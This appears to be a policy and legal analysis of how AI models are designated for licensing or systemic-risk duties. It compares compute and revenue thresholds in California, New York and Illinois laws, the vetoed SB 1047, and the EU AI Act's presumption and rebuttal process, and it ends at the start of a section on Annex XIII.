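# Regulatory discretion in designating AI systems as systemic risks for licensing

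## What it means to designate an AI system for licensing

In AI regulation, designation is an official decision that a particular system or firm belongs to a category that carries special legal duties. A licensing regime cannot work without it. If a law requires a license to train or release a dangerous AI system, someone has to decide which systems count as dangerous before they cause any harm.

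It is hard to designate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Engineers can design a crash test for a car because they know what common accidents look like, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its uses when training ends, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Proposals therefore rely on proxies for danger. The article's examples include the amount of computation used in training, dangerous capabilities, being more advanced than the generation of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and, in one draft statute, a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

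These stand-ins vary in how much they leave an official to decide, from almost nothing to nearly everything. Discretion is the official's power to choose between outcomes that the law leaves open. It matters most for systems that the criteria neither clearly include nor clearly exclude.

### A license and the lighter duties

A license permits its holder to do something the law otherwise forbids. Guha and colleagues give the example of a vaccine maker in the United States, which submits its studies and draft labels to the Food and Drug Administration and then waits for a review that sometimes includes a plant inspection. Export licensing is looser, and agencies often decide case by case. Officials in such regimes can have discretion over two separate decisions, who needs a license and who gets one, and designation concerns only the first.

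An AI license could cover different activities. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates three stages: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model on it, and deploying the result. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The choice of stage limits the evidence a regulator can use to designate a system. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator can assess only the training plan and the amount of computation it calls for. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base a pre-training duty on capabilities nobody can yet observe.

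Registration is less demanding than licensing. A developer files information about itself or its model with the government and may then go ahead. Someone who agrees to act for a foreign government in the United States, for example, registers with the Justice Department. Notification is narrower still, since the developer tells an authority that a particular event has occurred, such as a serious incident. In an audit, an examiner checks a model or a company's practices against set criteria, and a bad result stops a release only if some other provision gives it that effect. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay for harm after it has happened. Smith reports that people who prefer licensing to liability worry that the harms of some advanced systems could be too severe to address only afterwards.

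A rule's label does not reliably show whether it is a licensing requirement. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so the process is a form of licensing. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure duty can be so expensive that it works as a license or a ban. A better guide is whether a developer must wait for the authority's decision before proceeding, as a license requires and registration does not.

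By that measure, neither the European Union's AI Act nor US state laws on frontier models (roughly, the most capable models of their time) impose licensing. A company whose model the EU classifies as posing systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, but the classification does not require the company to get permission before release. The state laws also place duties on developers without requiring them to wait for approval.

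Their methods of designation still bear on licensing, because a law can define a category separately from the obligations that come with it. A legislature could require a license for models in the EU's category without changing the definition. The difficulties of designation would carry over and grow, because more depends on choosing the class well when, as Guha and colleagues say of most licensing proposals, the class is smaller and more heavily burdened. A lack of disputes under a lighter regime is weak evidence that designation would go as smoothly under licensing, since a company has less reason to fight a designation that brings extra paperwork than one that could block a product launch.

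A license requirement would also have to withstand legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025) examine model licensing under the US Constitution in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. They also list administrative law as a constraint, which affects an agency's authority and how its decisions are reviewed.

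### What "systemic risk" means

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) write that it entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a central-bank study, and became firmly established in EU law after the 2008 crisis. In a much-cited definition, the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott described systemic risk as the probability that a whole system breaks down, rather than just its individual parts. Schwarcz, a legal scholar, later stressed the mechanism, in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks spread to others. On this understanding, a bank is a systemic concern because of its connections, and the sophistication of its business matters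 little.

The AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that other firms build on the model.

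Hacker and colleagues consider it a conceptual mistake to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. A small model embedded in critical infrastructure could do widespread damage yet fall outside the category, while a huge model that hardly anyone uses falls within it. They point to image generators well behind the frontier that people use to produce fake nude pictures of real people. An older model can also drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if its risks and users haven't changed. They propose separating two questions that the Act combines: which models pose systemic risk, and which should bear the extra duties. A legislature may have good reasons to burden only some risky models, such as sparing small firms or concentrating scarce enforcement staff, but it should present that as a choice.

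The criticism is persuasive as an account of risk. For a licensing authority, though, capability has one practical advantage over connection, because it can be tested before release. Nobody can observe how widely a model has spread, or what depends on it, until people use it. An authority that must decide before launch therefore cannot rely on reach as the EU's Digital Services Act does. That law regulates online platforms that are already operating, and its strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

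### Four ways to draw the line

Heron is a hypothetical model that a mid-sized company trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure training computation. It has a few hundred business customers. Its results on most tests are mediocre, but it is unusually good at finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

**A fixed number.** The legislature writes a compute threshold into the statute, say 10²⁵ FLOP, and allows no exceptions. Heron needs a license. Its developer could have worked this out before training began, and can dispute only the arithmetic. The legislature has the final say, and it decided before Heron existed. If the company had stopped training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than it used, it would not have needed a license, even if the model had been just as good at finding software flaws.

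A threshold can create a **rebuttable presumption**. Crossing it puts Heron in the category automatically, but the developer may show that Heron does not belong there. Article 51 of the AI Act creates one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron's developer would submit the mediocre test results, and an official would ask about the software flaws. The developer bears the burden of proof, so Heron stays in the category if the evidence is inconclusive.

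**Listed criteria.** The statute lists considerations such as computation, capabilities and number of users, and an official weighs them. Heron's small customer base is a reason not to designate it, while its skill at finding flaws is a reason to do so. Two conscientious officials could lawfully reach opposite results. The official has to justify designation, which tends to help the company in doubtful cases. But training with slightly less computation no longer guarantees that a system will avoid designation.

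In an **individual order**, the government names Heron and requires a license for that model alone, perhaps after a single worrying report. The government can act quickly and on evidence that nobody had thought to put on a list. But the developer may have been unable to foresee the order, and a rival with a nearly identical model needs no license until it receives its own order. The license requirement that the US government imposed on models of the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 is an example of an individual order.

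Regulators can combine these methods. Schuett and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an initial filter to select models for closer assessment, which then determines whether further duties apply. They reason that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to investigate in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must guess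 what they require and for those who must apply them. People are more likely to conform to a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

For AI, the cost argument favors a numerical threshold for most models and case-by-case judgment for the few near the frontier. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues wrote. No agency could weigh criteria for each, but a numerical threshold settles nearly all of them with very little work. Officials do have time to study each of the few frontier models, which are also the ones lawmakers know least about when they set rules in advance.

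Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how complex that content is, a distinction that debates over compute thresholds often miss. A legislature could fix in advance a battery of tests and a pass mark for each, and that would still be a rule. The single figure of 10²⁵ is crude because it is simple, and a more detailed rule would be less so. But according to Guha and colleagues, machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify a property such as catastrophic risk, so nobody can yet write the detailed version with confidence.

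Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators of frontier AI begin largely with principles, their term for what Kaplow calls standards, then watch closely how developers apply them and move towards rules as understanding improves. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation rests on stated assumptions, among them that the risks are poorly understood and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. It also concerns the safety measures developers must take rather than who falls under the regime. A company can work with a vague duty to be careful more easily than with uncertainty over whether it needs permission at all, and Schuett and colleagues insist in the same chapter that developers must be able to tell whether a regulation covers them before they have to comply.

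Predictable rules are easier to avoid, because a developer who knows exactly where the threshold is can stay just below it. Guha and colleagues expect companies to look for designs that avoid registration, and they cite research in which better algorithms gave smaller models some capabilities associated with frontier ones. Regulators might therefore have to keep lowering a size threshold. A standard prevents this kind of avoidance, but the official who weighs capabilities depends heavily on what the developer reports. Some of those reports can be checked only through an audit that the agency may lack the staff or power to carry out.

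### The two errors

Any method of designation can err by requiring a license for a harmless system (a false positive, or over-inclusion) or by missing a dangerous one (a false negative, or under-inclusion). Schuett and colleagues observe that a cautious regime will include more systems to avoid missing dangerous ones, while a permissive regime will include fewer to avoid needless burdens. Raising a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP exempts both harmless and dangerous models. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence about the models themselves.

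*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that established companies such as OpenAI can absorb the expense of approval before release far more easily than startups can, so a license becomes a barrier to entry. Needless licenses also take up the regulator's attention. Guha and colleagues warn that an agency with too many filings is more likely to overlook the ones that matter, so a category drawn too widely can itself cause the regulator to miss risky systems.

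If a regulator fails to designate a system that should be licensed, it may be unable to correct the mistake later. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can download and modify the model, and designating it afterward does not retrieve the copies. A mistaken designation is easier to reverse, although the company does not get back the months it lost. It is also easier to notice, because a company that has to apply for a needless license will complain, while the public may learn of a missed system only after it causes damage. Weighing these two errors in a doubtful case requires probabilities that regulators seldom have.

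A correct decision can also become wrong over time. Developers update their models often, and users extend them with further training, new prompting techniques and additional software tools, sometimes with large gains in performance. Heron might not need a license in March but need one by June, under the same name and with almost the same training computation. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is so substantial that the developer must apply again. The legislature has to settle that question separately, however it first defined which systems need a license.

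## State laws that fix the threshold in the statute

California, New York and Illinois leave officials almost no say over which AI models they regulate, because each legislature wrote the same two numerical thresholds into its statute. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national framework because they apply to practically any major developer whose models people in those states can use.

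### What the two numbers trigger

California's SB 53 sets one threshold for computation and another for revenue. The copy in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

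The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same two tests, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The web version of the Illinois law gives the threshold as "1026" operations instead of 10²⁶ because the exponent formatting is missing.

A developer that meets only the computation test has modest duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report listing facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

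A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides on release and protects its model weights. It must summarize its risk assessments with each release and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models it uses internally. These requirements are broadly similar across the states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
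|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
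| First official recommendations on changing the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The disclosure statement is the closest these laws come to a license. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the statement is a registration that covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither law lets the agency refuse one because the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

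### Who decides a doubtful case

No official designates developers under these laws. Each developer adds up its own computation and decides whether it is covered. If the California attorney general disagrees, the state can sue for a civil penalty, and a court would then have to decide whether the model passed 10²⁶ operations, based on training records that the developer holds. In New York and Illinois, the agency can also impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement after notice and a hearing, so it would first have to decide whether the developer is covered.

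All three laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. They don't mention abandoned runs, small experiments, or the computation a company spends generating artificial training data. A developer at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could be above or below the threshold depending on which of these it counts.

The word "foundation" also leaves some room for argument. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, but none of these criteria is numerical. A model that only predicts the weather would probably fall outside the definition, however much computation went into it.

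Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at finding software flaws, used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the state threshold, so its developer owes none of these duties. An official alarmed by its test results could do nothing under these statutes.

### Who may change the numbers

The agencies can only recommend changes to the definitions. California's Department of Technology must review them every year and report to the Legislature on whether to update them. Among other things, SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the Legislature passes a new law. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must include any "recommended updates" in a yearly report, but nothing in the act lets it change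 a definition itself.

New York is slightly less clear. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act grants rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider additional reporting requirements. This authority plausibly covers a rule on how to count operations from abandoned training runs. It is much harder to read as permission to replace 10²⁶ with another figure, because such a rule would contradict the definition it was supposed to implement. The act also requires the office to include recommended updates in its annual report, which would be odd if the office could make those updates itself.

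The agencies' one power of designation concerns how developers comply. Each state's agency can name a federal law or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, and a developer that follows the federal document counts as complying with those rules. In Illinois, the substitute must also require independent audits. No agency can use this power to bring a model under the law.

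An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to address opposition concerns. The same amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

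### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

The year before, the California Legislature had been willing to delegate much more. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set both compute thresholds by regulation and updated them every year, but the cost floors would have remained in the statute.

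The agency would have had to consider how much computation went into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, along with federal thresholds and outside comments. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulation before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. This discretion would have applied to a whole class of models, so neither body could have singled out or excused a particular one.

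The fixed cost floor limited that discretion. The $100 million floor and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations coincide when one dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. If the price of computing then fell by half, a developer could use nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations and stay under $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the floor would have exempted larger and larger models, and the agency could not have stopped this by lowering the compute threshold.

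SB 1047 would not have created a license either, but its duties were far heavier than those of SB 53. Before training a model, the developer would have needed a safety protocol, security against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm.

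Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

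Newsom's point about small models was still sound two years later. His point about settings is less convincing against duties that begin before training, when nobody can know where customers will use the model. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". SB 53 places a lighter burden on developers, so covering the wrong models does less harm. Newsom had also called adaptability critical, yet the numbers in the law he signed are harder to change than those in the bill he rejected.

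### How to estimate training computation

A common formula for a language model's main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training data. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

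Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk and well below the states' threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the state threshold.

The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number used. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training computation would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ tenfold in training computation.

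Engineers can check the result against the hardware. Suppose the company has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of capacity. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer can do this calculation fairly accurately from its own logs, but an outsider often has to guess every number in it.

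SB 1047's threshold was a total of 10²⁶ operations, but the Assembly committee's analysis gives it as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, an implausibly high speed for a computer. The bill did use a rate elsewhere, defining the computing clusters whose operators had separate duties by a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take less than 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

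### Why legislatures chose computation

A threshold based on computation fits well with the considerations that SB 53 lists for revising its definitions. A company plans how much computation to use before training begins, so SB 53 can cover a developer that has started training and *intends* to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Chip purchases and cloud-computing bills also give auditors evidence to examine.

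Computation has also tracked capability reasonably well, since developers have improved models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. But the relationship is loose and has become looser in several ways.

If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model two years from now with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the three states' laws would cover the later model, even though it would be equally capable.

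Distillation is a more direct way for a capable model to fall below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. None of the three laws expressly provides for adding the large model's computation to the small one's total. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to a commentary on JD Supra. New York dropped this protection against a known weakness when it amended the act to match California.

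Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, can add a lot of capability after the main training run. The statutes address this better than critics of compute thresholds might expect, because they expressly count the compute it uses. But that compute is hard for outsiders to estimate, because the formula above leaves it out and they have little idea how many attempts a developer had its model make.

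Computation used to run the model after training doesn't count toward the threshold. Many current models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more time. A customer who pays for ten times as many steps may get a noticeably more capable system, but its training total stays the same.

If a threshold is based on training computation, a regulator may rank a less capable model above a more capable one. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needed less training computation than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into further training of a smaller model. This is an outside estimate, and Epoch expected the dip to be temporary.

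Under SB 53, a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but its duties to publish a report and apply the safety framework cover only its frontier models. If its next model is better but falls below the threshold because it took only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the law requires neither for that model.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing. Epoch had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ by June 2025. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number above 10²⁶ at only a handful and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers models that are no longer remarkable and misses capable ones that needed less computation. Covering 200 models is manageable under a law that requires a web page, but a licensing agency would have a serious backlog with that many applications.

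### Computation as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler (2024) see compute as an initial filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and they argue that it should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. On this view, it matters little if the filter catches some harmless models, because the next stage will clear them.

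The state laws have a partial second stage, in which large developers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test their frontier models against them and apply safeguards accordingly. But the developer performs that assessment, and a good result doesn't exempt the model from the law. A legislature that attached a license to the same definition would have to add an official who can review a model above the statutory threshold and exempt it if it is harmless.

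The reply also doesn't address models below the threshold. A filter that catches too much is acceptable only if it also catches nearly every dangerous model, and distillation and better algorithms let dangerous models stay below the threshold. Defenders can answer that the threshold needs regular adjustment. That is a fair answer for SB 1047, under which an agency would have reviewed the threshold each year, but a weaker one for the three enacted laws, because each adjustment requires new legislation.

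### The revenue test

The $500 million revenue test is meant to spare small companies and has little to do with danger. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers. The attorneys general can seek civil penalties only against *large* frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still report a critical safety incident, but it faces no such penalty if it fails to.

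Revenue has the advantage that accountants already calculate it, and the rule on affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where investors pay for much of the training. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and sell nothing. It would not be "large", even though it could easily afford to write a safety framework. The test also takes effect late, since a company whose sales pass $500 million during 2027 becomes large only in January 2028.

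New York's original test handled the investor-funded laboratory better. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue figure, so the definition no longer depends on what the company does with AI. New York also dropped a second condition for frontier models, a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This made the definition of a frontier model wider and simpler. Uniformity between states has some value to developers, but New York gave up a better test to achieve it.

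A more thorough alternative would regulate mainly the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose that the law apply to developers with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development, and address their conduct as a whole. The state laws go only part of the way, because a company comes under them through a particular model and most of its duties concern such models. With a company-level trigger, the law would cover OpenAI because of the scale of its research, regardless of GPT-5's training compute, and would also cover a model that OpenAI used internally and never released.

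A test based on company spending suits duties such as security, internal testing and whistleblower protection, which apply more naturally to a company than to a model. It is harder to combine with licensing, because a release permit has to identify a specific model, and a company that spends billions on research will produce many models that need no permit. A spending test would also miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, which is the case that worried Newsom.

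## How the European Commission classifies models with systemic risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can classify a model as a systemic risk under the AI Act even if it used far less computation than the Act's threshold. This could include a small model distilled from a dangerous one. The Commission can also release a model above the threshold from this classification if the developer makes a strong enough case. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have neither power, and the small distilled model falls outside those states' laws.

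Classification brings extra safety duties but no license requirement. The Commission can still act after a model's release and, in serious cases, can restrict its availability in the EU, as a legal analysis on Mondaq explains. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles the cases. The Act calls a company that puts its model on the EU market a "provider".

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no measure for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offers a rough criterion, which is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess is not general-purpose,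 even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the criterion is indicative, a model can meet it without being general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still qualify.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The capability test and the presumption

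According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. Officials evaluate these capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, but the Act doesn't name any benchmarks or set a qualifying score. It also doesn't specify whether a model must match the most advanced models in every respect or in only one. Heron, whose one outstanding skill is finding software flaws, would qualify only under the second reading.

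The European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers the Commission's science service a method for deciding which capabilities qualify. The Commission published the study with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect official opinion.

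Because the capability test is so open, classification depends mostly on the presumption that applies at 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. Once a model crosses that threshold, the Commission does not have to prove anything about its abilities. Under *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the training total includes computation used to generate synthetic data. The US state laws leave unclear whether that computation counts.

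Article 51 classifies a model that reaches the frontier with compute below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the extra duties apply to its provider from that moment. Yet on the Commission's reading, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a sufficiently large modification to another highly capable model. The provider of a model below the threshold would have to recognize by itself that its model was among the most advanced, or wait for the Commission to notice.

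### Notification within two weeks

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use, including after release.

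In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. Heron's provider would report 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials have little to decide at this step, but the Commission depends on the provider's own figures and on its willingness to send them. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

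Under the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life. Further training adds to the model's total computation and doesn't create a new model that needs a new classification. A provider therefore cannot divide a large training effort into several small updates and count each one separately.

### Arguing against classification

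A provider can submit arguments against classification with its notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must demonstrate that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider cannot demonstrate this.

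A provider's most obvious argument is that its model is not very capable. To assess this, the European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, how they prepared the training data and the tools they expect the model to use. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Heron is only 20 percent above it, so its provider has a better case than the provider of a model at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission would still have to decide how much weight to give one outstanding ability.

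The guidelines make the presumption hard to rebut. The Commission will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" it, but the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The word does appear in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and the courts have already reviewed a failed rebuttal under that law. A provider could ask a court whether the Commission has made the AI Act's test stricter than its text allows.

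Early notification creates another difficulty because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which may come before training starts. The provider then has to show, using only a forecast, that its future model will fall short of models its competitors already have. By the time training ends, better models may exist and the new one may be ordinary, but Article 52 mentions only arguments submitted "with" the notification.

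Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. These steps protect the provider, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. This may be tolerable when the duties are testing and reporting, but if the same classification triggered a license requirement, a slow answer could delay a release for months.

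If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

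### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

A provider might admit that its model is among the most capable in the world and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument can succeed only if classification requires more than high capability. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, every frontier model would qualify, even one that could not do large-scale harm because its guardrails were near-perfect.

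The wording of Article 51 suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. A model that meets "any" of the article's conditions "shall be classified" this way, and having such capabilities is one of them. Recital 111 supports this reading because it derives systemic risk from particularly high capabilities and treats a model that has them as presenting the risk. Under the guidelines, too, the provider's duties begin as soon as the model meets one of the conditions.

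Article 52 is the best evidence for Hacker and colleagues' view. It allows a provider to argue that a model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition. The Commission does not limit this argument to models that used a lot of computation without becoming very capable. Its guidelines accept that a model with high-impact capabilities may, in some cases, not present systemic risks.

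The provisions are consistent with each other if high capability is enough to classify a model unless the provider proves that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission would then not have to prove the risk separately. The burden of proof matters most when little is known about a model's potential real-world effects, because the model would be classified if the provider had to disprove the risk, but not if the Commission had to prove it.

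Even so, a provider has few grounds for contesting classification under the guidelines. The European Commission does not accept safeguards such as guardrails, existing or planned, as a reason to exclude a highly capable model, reasoning that the provider must still keep assessing and reducing its risks. This is sensible for a law about safety duties, since a company that left the category because of its guardrails would no longer have to test them under these provisions.

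A provider could still dispute whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires. Hacker and colleagues compare several meanings of the word. If it referred to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, almost nothing would be systemic, because older models pose those risks too. If it covered any ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, many more problems would count. They conclude, with some regret, that the Act requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

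On that interpretation, a provider could try to show that its model gives an attacker little that older models don't already provide. It would presumably have to show this for each of the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice, which is expert guidance for providers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The argument is hardest to make for a model with new abilities, which is probably appropriate.

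### Designation under Annex XIII

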